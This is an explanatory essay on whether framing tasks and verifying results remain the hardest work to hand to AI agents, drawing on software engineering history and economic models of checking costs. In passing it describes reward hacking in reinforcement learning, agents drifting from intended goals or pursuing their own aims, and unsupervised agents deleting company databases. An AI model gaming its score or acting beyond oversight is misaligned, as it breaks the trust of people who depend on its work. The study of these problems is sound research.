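# Are Framing the Problem and Verifying the Result the Hardest Parts of Work to Delegate to AI?

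## What framing, execution, verification and acceptance mean

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little or no human input along the way. People now give agents work in software, office administration and research that they used to give to colleagues. Such work begins when someone decides what the problem is and what would count as solving it. Someone then produces a result, and finally someone checks the result and decides whether to use it. Many people think the first and last stages will take longer to automate than the middle one. Some find this reassuring, since whoever sets the goals and accepts the results would seem to stay in charge. Whether framing the problem and verifying the result are the hardest parts to delegate depends a good deal on what "hardest" means, and on where one stage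 stops and the next starts.

### A request to make search faster

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to "make search faster". The request is an underspecified task, meaning it leaves out information the agent needs to do what she wants.

A request to make the site's search faster leaves open which customers should benefit. A typical search might take half a second while one in every hundred takes six, and a change that speeds up the typical search may do nothing for the slow ones. Customers with old phones may be waiting for the product pictures rather than for the search itself. An agent can also save time by making the search less accurate. It might ignore misspelt words, or show results it stored last night, when some of the items have since sold out. Either might infuriate the manager. She may also have picked the wrong problem. If customers are leaving because of the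 delivery charges, a faster search won't fix that.

*Framing* is choosing which problem to work on and deciding what would count as solving it. It produces a *specification*, the statement of the task and its success criteria that goes to whoever does the work. The manager's specification might require that, at the busiest hour, 95 searches in 100 return within 300 milliseconds, and that at least 98 per cent of a list of 1,000 common queries give the same first ten products as before. *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) recommends rewriting vague requirements so that they can be tested. Its example contrasts a "real-time response" to status queries with a limit of two seconds for one type of query and ten for another. Boehm pointed out that without a specification there is nothing to test against. He also observed that teams put off writing one, partly because it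 takes hard thinking and partly because writing code feels like progress.

*Execution* is producing a result from the specification. The agent measures where the time goes, builds a new index of the catalogue and rewrites the slowest database queries. *Verification* is checking whether the result meets the specification. Here a program can do it by replaying an hour of recorded traffic, timing the responses and comparing the lists of products. Suppose 95 in 100 searches come back within 280 milliseconds and the lists match for 985 of the 1,000 queries. Then the work passes verification.

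The manager then looks at the fifteen queries that changed and finds that most are for winter coats, which the shop badly needs to sell this month. The specification doesn't forbid these changes. Deciding whether to release the new search to customers is a matter of *acceptance*, which means judging that a result serves the purpose behind the specification and taking responsibility for using it. She may reject work that passed every test or accept work that narrowly failed one.

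### Building the product right and building the right product

Software engineers have long used two terms, verification and validation, for the difference between the timing test and the winter coats. Boehm defined both in a 1984 article, and UC Irvine's course slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) give his formal definitions. To verify is to determine whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements from the previous phase, and to validate is to evaluate the software at the end of development for compliance with its requirements. These definitions are hard to tell apart, since both compare software with a list of requirements. Boehm's informal version is clearer, and it is the one engineers remember. According to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, someone who verifies asks "am I building the product right?" and someone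 who validates asks "am I building the right product?"

Later definitions focus on use. Those in SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, concern whether a system achieves its goals in the setting where people will operate it. According to one of them, validation often involves acceptance by outside customers. Acceptance in the sense above is validation plus a commitment to use the result and answer for what happens.

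Boehm (1979) argued in *Software Engineering* that an engineer who turns an arbitrary set of specifications into a correct program has not discharged his full responsibility, because the product must also be useful to people. His example was an order-processing project whose programmers did a "beautiful job" of top-down structured programming but had spent too little effort on defining what the top was. The finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the manual procedure it replaced.

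The same gap is visible in current research on agents. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of systems that carry out digital work, write the assessment of an agent's work as

$$S_t = V(T, E_0, \tau_{0:t}, E_t, O_t).$$

Here $T$ is the task with its conditions for valid completion, $E_0$ and $E_t$ are the states of the files and applications at the start and at the moment of assessment, $\tau_{0:t}$ is the record of what the agent did in between, and $O_t$ is what it has produced. The verifier $V$ may be a program, a person or another AI model. In each case it takes $T$ as given, so if the manager forgot the coats when she wrote $T$, even a perfect verifier will pass the work. Xu and colleagues also call the agent "accountable for the result", but in their scheme this means that someone checks its result against the task, while customers who cannot find a coat will complain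 to the shop.

Verification can take over some of the work of acceptance. The manager could add a criterion that sales from search must not fall during a two-week trial, and a program could then check something that had needed her judgement before. But choosing that criterion and deciding that two weeks is long enough are part of framing, so she would be moving some of the work from the end of the job to the beginning. She would still have to decide whether the longer list of criteria is good enough to rely on.

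### Three meanings of "hardest to delegate"

People who call framing or verification the hardest part to delegate may be making any of three claims.

One is a claim about performance, that AI does this part worse than people do. A fair test would give the same vague request to agents and experienced managers, then have judges compare the resulting specifications without knowing who wrote them. The claim fails if managers frame problems as badly as agents do.

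Another claim is that framing, checking and deciding take up most of the human hours that remain. Suppose the search project used to take 40 hours of human work, with 4 for framing, 32 for execution and 4 for checking and deciding. An agent then takes over the execution and needs no help with it. Framing, checking and deciding now make up all of the remaining eight hours, up from 20 per cent of the original 40, although none of them has become harder. The claim can therefore be true just because the agent took over execution, even if it could also do the other eight hours of work well and nobody has asked it to. Economic models that treat human checking as the scarce resource rest on a similar argument about cost.

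Most reports from software companies are evidence of this sort. A 2026 article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that making code easier to produce has not brought features to customers much sooner, because product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance and compliance caused the delays. It cites a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. She said that verification, code review and security now slow her team down, while writing code, writing tests and tidying up old code rarely do any more. This is only one team's experience, but it is informative because few teams rely on agents as heavily. A team may keep people on review because the agents miss things, because it is cautious, or because nobody has compared the two, so her account does not show that agents review code worse than her engineers do.

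The remaining claim is that people should not hand this part over, however well AI does it. The owner of the shop might want a person to decide what the shop is for, even if an agent would choose more profitably, because a person can answer to the staff and the customers. Measuring hours and error rates cannot settle whether the owner is right. Performance matters somewhat, since people have a reason to keep framing problems themselves while agents do it badly. That reason no longer applies once agents improve, but people who worry about responsibility or control will still object.

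In practice the claims are hard to separate. According to the O'Reilly article, Fung's team lets AI make a first pass over style, bugs and tests, and sends code that touches security or legal risk to human experts. The article describes this as AI handling surface correctness while "humans own consequential judgment". The team probably relies on experts both because they catch more and because someone has to be answerable when a security hole gets through, but a better model would weaken only the first reason.

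Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A time sheet cannot show that agents check work badly. Even if agents check well on a benchmark, that does not show that people should let them decide what to release.

### Older sources of the idea

The idea that the difficulty lies in setting the problem is much older than AI agents. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who thought machines would cope, gave it one of its first careful treatments. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the features that make a problem well structured. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, together with a mechanical process for applying it. Others include a way to represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between, and the requirement that all of this take only a practical amount of computation. Designing a house has none of these features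 at the outset. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, and the architect has no test to tell a right house from a wrong one.

Simon described how architects manage anyway. While thinking about the house, an architect remembers the heating system, then recalls or looks up the requirement that it hold 70 degrees indoors when it is five below zero outside. He now has a problem he can calculate. The work is well structured at each step, even though the project as a whole is not. Simon concluded that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that AI could solve the ill-structured ones without any new kind of process, by alternating ordinary problem solving with recall from a very large memory. The programs of his day lacked such a memory, but large language models have since supplied something much like it.

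Simon saw merit in the view that people spend much of their effort structuring problems and only a fraction solving them afterwards. But he rejected the stronger view that all the real problem solving happens in the structuring. He and his colleague Allen Newell had argued that, if it did, a person who faced a series of similar tasks would find only the first of them a problem. Simon thus accepted something close to the claim about time above, and saw no barrier in principle behind the claim about performance. His case was closer to a forecast than a finding, because it rested on analysis and a few early programs.

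In the same year Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, took a more pessimistic view in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". They called the problems of social policy "wicked". Such problems have no definitive formulation, no rule for when to stop, and solutions that are better or worse rather than true or false. Planners therefore have little to verify a solution against, and are left with something like acceptance by many people who may want different things.

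Programmers know the idea best from Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986). The paper divides the difficulties of software into accidents, such as awkward programming languages and slow machines, and essence, which is working out a complicated structure of concepts. Brooks wrote that the hardest part of the job is "deciding precisely what to build". He thought that clients do not know what they want and cannot fully specify a modern product until they have tried some versions of it. Others have gone further and argued that framing and execution cannot be separated at all. Brooks expected little help from mathematical proofs that programs are correct, because even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and much of the work is debugging the specification.

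Brooks supported this with arithmetic. Unless accidental work takes more than nine-tenths of all effort, eliminating it cannot make anyone ten times as productive. In the search project, execution took 32 of the 40 hours, so eliminating it would increase productivity at most fivefold.

People sometimes draw more from his argument than it supports. It concerns where human programmers spend their effort when they work for human clients, which is the claim about time, and he had no AI agents to compare them with. He also divided the work differently from the split between framing and execution. He counted design as part of the essence, along with specification and testing the concepts, but an agent that builds a program from a specification has to do a lot of design.

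Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how a machine could go from the statement of a problem to a finished program, outside a few well-defined fields such as sorting, but that view is now out of date. Xu and colleagues report that by October 2026 people were delegating complex tasks to agents in software engineering, office work, business operations and scientific research, and that with suitable orchestration, agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could support work that runs over several days and many sessions. These agents have also taken over some of the work of assessing and revising their own results, which people used to do.

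## The view that human direction and checking will limit what AI can do

Many economists and computer scientists expect agents to make execution very cheap while people still choose the problems and check the results. If they are right, people will limit how quickly most jobs get done, however fast the agents become. The simplest argument for this view comes from computer engineering.

### Amdahl's law on a ten-hour job

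In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl considered how much a program gains from extra processors when some of its steps have to run one after another. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $N$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}.$$

However large $N$ gets, this factor cannot exceed $1/(1-p)$.

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, with one hour for framing the problem, eight for execution and one for checking the result, so $p$ is 0.8. An agent that executes ten times as fast as the person cuts the eight hours to 48 minutes, so the job takes 2.8 hours and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Making the agent another ten times faster saves only 43 minutes more. If execution took no time at all, two hours of human work would remain and the job would go five times as fast, the same limit as for the search project,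 where execution also took four-fifths of the time.

The parts left over aren't necessarily hard in themselves. If a machine could frame problems and check results instantly but couldn't execute anything, the job would take eight hours, all spent on execution, and by the same arithmetic execution would be the bottleneck.

The two hours spent on framing and checking could also change. Someone who did not do the work may need longer to check it. If checking took three hours instead of one, the job would be only 2.5 times as fast, even if execution took no time. If AI instead halved the time for both framing and checking, the job would be ten times as fast. Anyone who predicts a lasting limit therefore has to explain why the human hours won't shrink.

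Software is a good place to look for this limit, because agents have advanced further there than in other professions. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They argue that AI compresses the execution layer and leaves deciding and delivering largely unchanged. Their main quantitative evidence is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to code, by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent when autonomous agents were added. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent.

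Amdahl's formula gives a rough check on these figures. If writing code became 2.8 times faster and finished jobs, measured by releases, became 1.3 times faster, then writing code made up about 36 per cent of the work. Using the eightfold increase in lines of code that Narayanan and Kapoor also report, the estimate is about 26 per cent. Both estimates fit the older studies they cite, in which developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding. The small rise in releases is therefore about what one would expect if agents had sped up coding and little else. The check is crude, since commits and lines measure activity rather than speed, and developers may be putting more into each release.

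Even so, framing and checking may not be the only work left to people. Mert Demirer, who co-wrote the study, told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people step in to complete because AI isn't good at them. These tasks are part of execution, and better agents could take them over. Demand may be another limit. In the part of the study on mobile apps, people did not use the resulting apps any more than before.

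### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason why the human hours might not shrink, which is that computing keeps getting cheaper and expert attention doesn't. They compare two costs for every task $i$. The cost to automate the task is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_i$ is the task's entropy, or how much someone would have to measure to get the task right. Business strategy has high entropy because success depends on many subtle things that are costly to measure. $K_C$ is computing power, $A$ is public knowledge and $K_{IP}$ is private knowledge, such as a firm's logs of unusual cases. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating each task.

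The cost to verify the result is

$$c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}},$$

where $w$ is the wage of an expert, $t_{fb}(i)$ is the feedback delay and $S_{nm}$ is the expert's experience. The feedback delay is the time it takes for the truth about a result to emerge. Programmers learn of a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience lowers the cost because experts can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them.

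This formula multiplies the wage by the whole delay, even if the expert spends only an hour looking at the work. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that she is responsible for any mistake until it is found. If the manager of the online shop needs a two-week trial to learn whether the new search hurts sales, they count the full two weeks, not just the hour she spends reading the sales figures. This is reasonable if a mistake could ruin her, but otherwise it probably overstates the cost, since she can check other work while she waits.

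Firms hand a task to agents when automating it costs less than the wage, and people can afford to check it when checking costs less than a budget $B$. These two tests sort all work into four zones. Suppose an economy has ten tasks of equal size. Agents can do eight of them affordably, people can check five affordably, and four pass both tests.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
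|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: 4 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 4 tasks |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone: 1 task | Pure tacit zone: 1 task |

The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that pass both tests, here 0.4. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks agents can do affordably minus the share people can check affordably, here 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The gap is smaller than the share of tasks that agents can do but people can't afford to check, which is 0.4, because it also subtracts the artisan task, which people can check but no agent is doing.

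The gap can be negative while agents do unchecked work. If, out of ten tasks, agents could do four and people could check five, with two tasks in common, the gap would be −0.1 and two tasks would still be in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues point out that the gap is a net figure and that the unchecked share drives the risk. They use the gap anyway because it equals the unchecked share once agents can do everything, but before then it can mislead. In their equation for how far agents drift from what people intended, agents drift only when the gap is positive, so the two unchecked tasks would cause no drift.

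Catalini and colleagues expect that in the runaway risk zone, firms will release unchecked work rather than wait for checkers whenever someone else will bear most of the damage. Murray's article about their research, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, describes reviewers who cannot keep up with the volume of code and adds that "often, the code ships anyway". On this account, a shortage of checkers limits how much useful work society gets from agents, but not how much work the agents do.

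The formula for this waste is $X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$, where $L_a$ is the amount of agent work, $\tau$ is the degree to which it matches what people intended, and $s_v$ is now the share of the agents' work that people can check. In the example, people can check half of the eight tasks that agents do. If $\tau$ is 0.9, the waste is 0.1 × 0.5, or a twentieth of the agents' work. Either better agents or more checkers would reduce the waste. If $\tau$ rose to 0.99, the waste would fall to a two-hundredth without anyone checking more.

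Catalini and colleagues expect firms to reorganise into an "AI sandwich" of human intent, machine execution and human verification. Directors at the top turn vague aims into instructions for many agents. At the bottom, experts called "liability underwriters" look for hidden mistakes and take responsibility for the results. Wu (2026) summed this up as "the pyramid becomes a sandwich" in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk at a town hall meeting held by a Californian state senator.

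They expect agents to take over much of the judgement involved in spotting opportunities and choosing what to do about them, but they expect a lasting shortage of human checking. A manager who can tell good work from bad when one agent produces it may be overwhelmed when a hundred do. Early adoption also fits this view, since the first popular AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

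### How much the cost model establishes

Part of the conclusion follows from a definition. Catalini and colleagues divide work into measurable and non-measurable parts, and they reclassify any checking that becomes measurable as execution. For example, when a programmer's judgement of some code becomes an automated test, they count it as machine work instead of human work. The checking left to humans is therefore hard to automate by definition. The definition does not determine whether that will be half of all checking or a tenth.

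They also model the effect of experience on the cost of checking in two ways. In their core model the wage is fixed, so more experience makes checking cheaper, and they worry that automation will remove the junior jobs in which future checkers learn. In an extension, wages rise faster than experience, so more experience makes checking more expensive. Suppose an expert with four times the experience earns eight times the wage. Each check then costs twice as much, even though she checks four times as efficiently. In this case it is unclear whether training more experts would lower the cost, because that depends on how the supply of experts affects their wages, which the model leaves out.

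AI could also do the checking. Catalini and colleagues accept that growing computing power would push the cost towards zero, but they assume a large penalty because the agent and its checker share blind spots. The pessimistic forecast depends heavily on the size of that penalty, which they do not estimate.

They also haven't fitted the rest of the model to data, and the curves in their figures are illustrations. In *Import AI 447*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark summarized the paper sympathetically but wondered whether its economics was "theory slop". He thought the equations seemed more for show than for supporting the argument. That is a little harsh, since separating the cost of doing work from the cost of checking it is useful, and the four zones follow from that distinction. But the claim that the gap will keep widening comes from assuming that computing power grows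 quickly and human experience doesn't.

Economists also disagree about whether firms will buy too little checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that they will, since a firm pays the full cost of its checks but would bear only part of the damage they prevent, and other firms benefit from the methods it develops. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a model in which owners pay to keep agents from pursuing a high score instead of useful work. If all owners check more, useful production expands and wages rise, which reduces the return each owner expected. Where firms don't share a common risk, a small coordinated cut in checking would raise welfare. A common risk strengthens the case for checking, because checks then make losses less likely for everyone. In that case, moving some money from AI capacity to checking raises welfare, even where more checking at unchanged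 capacity would not.

For a single worker, the choice is easier to see in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which includes the option of not delegating at all. If she hands over the whole task, her expected cost is

$$C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w.$$

$C_a$ is the cost of using the agent, and $C_v(s)$ is the cost of checking its work with thoroughness $s$. The last term is the expected cost of repairs. The agent fails with probability $1-p_a$, she detects the failure with probability $\phi(s)$, and she then redoes the task herself at cost $C_w$.

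Suppose the task would take her eight hours, using the agent takes half an hour, and a two-hour check catches every mistake. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. With an agent that succeeds four times in five, delegating takes her 0.5 + 2 + 1.6 = 4.1 hours on average, about half the time of doing it herself. At a success rate of 30 per cent it takes 8.1 hours, so she is better off without the agent. The break-even rate is about 31 per cent, and a slight improvement in the agent around that point can move someone from delegating nothing to delegating everything. She could also skip the check and spend only half an hour, since she would neither look for mistakes nor fix them, but that would leave her employer with the mistakes.

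### Liang's model of novel decisions

All of this assumes that the agent already knows what to do. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) focuses on the effort of telling the agent what to do. Liang treats a task as a sequence of $E$ small decisions. The *novelty fraction*, $\nu$, is the share of those decisions in which the agent can't infer what the person wants. For example, an agent working on the shop's search can infer that customers want to see the right prices, but it probably can't infer that the shop must sell its winter coats this month.

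Human effort has four parts in this model. Specification is telling the agent what it could not infer, verification is checking its output, and correction is fixing its mistakes. Decomposition is splitting the task into pieces the agent can handle. Liang gives each an average cost per decision and adds them up:

$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E.$$

This rests on five assumptions, and Liang considers what would happen if each of them failed.

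| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The decisions are roughly independent, so each needs its own instruction | One general instruction can settle many decisions |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The agent guesses some novel decisions correctly, which lowers effort per decision |
| People must inspect output in proportion to its size | Tests or proofs can check it with little human effort |
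| The person knows what she wants and can communicate it | She discovers it from partial results and has to stay involved, or the agent pursues aims of its own |
| The agent does not learn during the task | Early instructions make later ones unnecessary |

Liang then simulates tasks of up to 5,000 decisions. Specifying one novel decision takes one unit of effort, and correcting a mistake takes two. The ordinary agent gets 95 per cent of routine decisions right but only 30 per cent of novel ones, even after the person has explained what she wants. The capable agent gets 99 per cent of routine decisions and 70 per cent of novel ones right, and it catches 80 per cent of its own mistakes. For both agents, 30 per cent of the decisions are novel.

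A reader can reproduce the results by hand. Per decision, the ordinary agent makes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 mistakes on novel matters and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 on routine ones. Correcting these takes the person 2 × 0.245 = 0.49 units. The capable agent makes 0.097 mistakes and leaves a fifth of them for the person, which take her about 0.04 units to correct.

| Human effort per decision | Ordinary agent | Capable agent |
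|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Verification | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Correction | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The table omits decomposition because Liang left it out of the simulation. With the ordinary agent, most of the effort goes into correction. With the capable agent, nearly all of that correction effort disappears, and specification makes up five-sixths of the remaining effort. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become the main constraint as agents improve, but Liang's results suggest that framing will.

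They do so because Liang gives both agents the same novelty fraction. The capable agent executes better and catches more of its own mistakes, but it is no better at working out what the person wants. If it could infer enough to bring the novelty fraction down to 0.1, total effort would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14. Liang agrees that the fraction shrinks as agents learn from experience across tasks and considers the speed of that decline the most important part of the model, but the simulation provides no evidence about how fast it shrinks.

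The limit may be tighter for teams than for individuals. Liang extends the model to several people who each direct agents and have to fit their results together. In one example, the best team for a large task without AI has 100 people and finishes in 100 units of time. With agents that cut each person's effort per decision to a tenth, the best team has 18 people and takes 55 units. A tenfold saving in effort makes the project less than twice as fast because each person produces far more work for the others to integrate. The example assumes that people do all the integration, but agents could do some of it.

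### What Liang assumed and what follows

Liang fitted a curve to the simulated results and found that human effort grows almost exactly in proportion to the size of the task. This is to be expected, because a task twice as long has twice as many decisions, and each decision takes the same effort on average. Liang acknowledges this and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping".

A bolder prediction from the same assumptions is that human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays fixed whatever the size, with nothing in between. Liang names this as the prediction most likely to be wrong. If the chance that the agent needs an instruction fell as $1/t$ by the $t$-th decision, a task of 1,000 decisions would need about seven or eight instructions, compared with 300 at a constant novelty fraction of 0.3. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no system learned like this during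 a task, since agents do not update their weights (the numbers that store what they learned in training) while they work. But an agent can also use what the person said earlier in the same task. Once the manager has explained about the winter coats, she shouldn't have to explain again for scarves. Researchers could measure how much effort this saves.

There is also a mistake in the discussion of checkpoints, the points at which a person stops to inspect the work. If every step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a task of $E$ steps succeeds with probability $p^E$. Even at 99 per cent reliability, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80 per cent reliable, the person has to inspect it every

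$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\log 0.8}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

steps. Liang writes that as agents improve, the frequency of checkpoints falls "only logarithmically with capability". The formula gives a much faster fall. The interval between checkpoints is 2 steps at 90 per cent reliability, 22 at 99 per cent and 223 at 99.9 per cent. A task of 1,000 steps would need about 500 checkpoints, then 45, then 4.

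Liang reports that each additional "nine" of reliability takes roughly the same engineering effort. If so, each such step makes the interval between checkpoints about ten times longer, and the effort needed grows as the logarithm of the interval. This suggests that better reliability could reduce the need for checkpoints. Another part of the paper also suggests this. In it, small errors accumulate at random until the work has strayed too far, and halving the typical error lets the agent go four times as long between checkpoints.

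But fewer checkpoints don't necessarily mean less checking. A person who checks every 223 steps has more to read each time than one who checks every two, and if she reads everything, the total is the same. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and that she finds and fixes all of them. She saves effort only if she can check a long stretch of work by running tests or looking at the final result instead of reading every step.

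Liang did not estimate the novelty fraction from data either. The paper cites a 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19 per cent slower on their own projects. Liang attributes the result to the tasks being highly novel to the AI, but nobody measured how novel they were. If the developers had become faster, a low novelty fraction would have explained that equally well. To test the model, researchers would have to estimate the fraction before people start work and then check whether it predicts how much help the agent needs.

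### Choosing to keep people in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on costs. Drawing on what software engineers say about their own work, they identify three real bottlenecks: deciding what to build, answering for what the team delivers, and having the deep understanding of the code and the business that both require. They do not expect better AI to remove these bottlenecks.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep making the decisions, for two reasons. First, deciding involves weighing what users need, what the market wants, what the organisation cares about and sometimes what regulators allow. Second, although firms will hand more decisions to AI as it improves, a decision that every firm can hand over gives none of them an advantage, so people will move on to higher-level decisions. For instance, once every shop has an agent tuning its search, the owners will compete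 over what to stock. Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

This explains why people would look for decisions where they add something, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find any. If an agent also chose the stock better than the owner did, she would lose money by insisting on choosing it herself, and competition would push her to stop. The argument holds only if people stay better than AI at the highest-level decisions, or at least add something to them, which is the point in dispute.

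On delivery, they consider it reckless for teams to release critical code that nobody has fully tested or understood, given how often agents still fail. They add that even if the technical problems go away, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy, and that liability law and industry-specific regulation already do much of this.

Some critics reply that paying people to supervise agents will prove too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that supervision is tiring, citing Simon Willison, a prominent developer who is mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. But they regard the stories of unsupervised agents deleting company databases as exceptions that attract attention because most teams are more careful. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to be careless wherever they can escape the consequences. Good data on how firms behave could settle much of this disagreement.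 Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of figures on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps in the data.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for jobs goes back to their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". In slides on the essay, Narayanan predicts that "most tasks in the future will be about specification & AI control". He compares this to the industrial revolution, which also redefined nearly all work. He and Kapoor liken the future software engineer to a crane operator, who lets the machine do the lifting and concentrates on controlling it.

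American employment figures give the forecast some support. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has long counted programmers, who mostly execute, separately from software engineers, who do more of the deciding and delivering. Programmers earn much less and their numbers have been shrinking, although Narayanan and Kapoor note that the decline began well before AI agents. They also cite Federal Reserve economists who found that software employment is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

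The forecast could come true even if people are no better than AI at framing problems or checking results. Radiologists have kept their jobs despite confident predictions that AI would replace them. Narayanan observes that this doesn't seem to be because of any identified ability at which they outperform AI, and he suggests that jobs may not be "mere bundles of tasks."

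## The view that checkability decides what is automated, at every stage

Catalini and colleagues, Liang, and Narayanan and Kapoor all divide work by stage. They expect agents to do the middle and people to keep framing, checking or both. Many AI researchers instead expect AI to take over *easy-to-check tasks* at every stage and to progress more slowly on everything else. An easy-to-check task is one whose results a program can test quickly and with few resources, so that an agent can keep correcting itself.

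Every stage of the online shop's search project contains work of both kinds.

| Stage | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Framing** | Finding which delay best predicts, in last year's records, that a customer will leave | Deciding whether the shop should compete on speed or on range |
| **Execution** | Rewriting a slow database query so that it returns the same products sooner | Designing a results page that customers enjoy using |
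| **Verification** | Finding searches that crash the new system | Judging whether the new code will be easy to change in two years |

If checkability determines what is automated, agents should master easy-to-check work at all three stages before hard-to-check work at any of them. If the stage determines it, they should master execution, whether easy or hard to check, before any framing.

### Verifier's law

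The AI researcher Jason Wei gave this view its best-known form in 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He notes that doing a task and checking it can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a moment to check. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

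Wei gives five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

The speed of the shop's search meets all five. Sales of winter coats meet the first and the last, since everyone wants more sales and can count them. But each trial takes two weeks, the shop can run only a few at once, and a cold spell could raise sales more than any change to the search.

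Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that a benchmark that failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it means there are few results on hard-to-check tasks to compare with the successes. The law is also difficult to refute, because its defenders can say that any task AI fails to solve is impossible.

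People can make a task easier to check by preparing the check in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of tests for a programming problem. The shop manager did the same when she listed 1,000 common queries and the products each should return. How easily a task can be checked therefore depends partly on how it is framed, and an employer who wants to delegate more can put more work into the tests.

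In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reaches a similar view by comparing AI with earlier computers. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write down its rules. Bookkeeping qualified because programmers could spell out every step. Today developers state an objective and use training to find a neural network that meets it, so the better question is whether a program can score the result. The AI must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each.

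AI cannot practise a good deal of business work because it cannot start each attempt afresh. The shop can replay an hour of recorded traffic as often as it likes, but it has no way to find out how different coats would have sold last winter. Where AI cannot practise, Karpathy thinks it has to rely on imitating people or on skills that carry over from other tasks. The weak point of any forecast based on checkability is how well skills carry over. If practice on code also improved an agent's commercial judgement, work that is hard to check would not lag behind for long.

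### Practice in training and repair at work

Checkability helps in two ways, one while developers train a model and one while an agent uses it to do a job.

The training method is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and developers adjust the model to favor what it did in the high-scoring attempts. Suppose a model tries to repair faulty code 16 times and three of the repairs pass the tests. Training makes the steps behind those three more likely. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Developers can repeat this process across huge numbers of tasks without a person reading any of the attempts. If the score is unreliable, the model learns whatever gets a high score, including tricks that don't fix the code. Getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*.

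During a job, the agent can write its own tests, run them, see which ones failed, change the code and run them again. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers this loop the main reason agents can now finish very large programming projects. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he explains that an agent can still finish even if it sometimes gets confused or makes a bad decision, because the tests reveal its mistakes. Several AIs can also write tests separately, so that one bad test does not ruin the project.

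A simple calculation shows how much repair can matter. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at random about once in every ten hours' worth of human work, and repairs a fraction $r$ of these mistakes before they do harm. The length of task that it completes half the time is then

$$T = \frac{10 \ln 2}{1-r} \text{ hours}.$$

An agent that repairs none of its mistakes can manage tasks of about 7 hours. Repairing nine mistakes in ten raises that length to 69 hours, and repairing 99 in 100 raises it to 693 hours, about four months of work. As $r$ approaches 1, the length grows without limit. Greenblatt expects something like this acceleration on easy-to-check tasks, with each doubling of task length easier than the last. Real mistakes are less random than the formula assumes, and he notes that success depends mostly on which task the agent gets rather than on luck.

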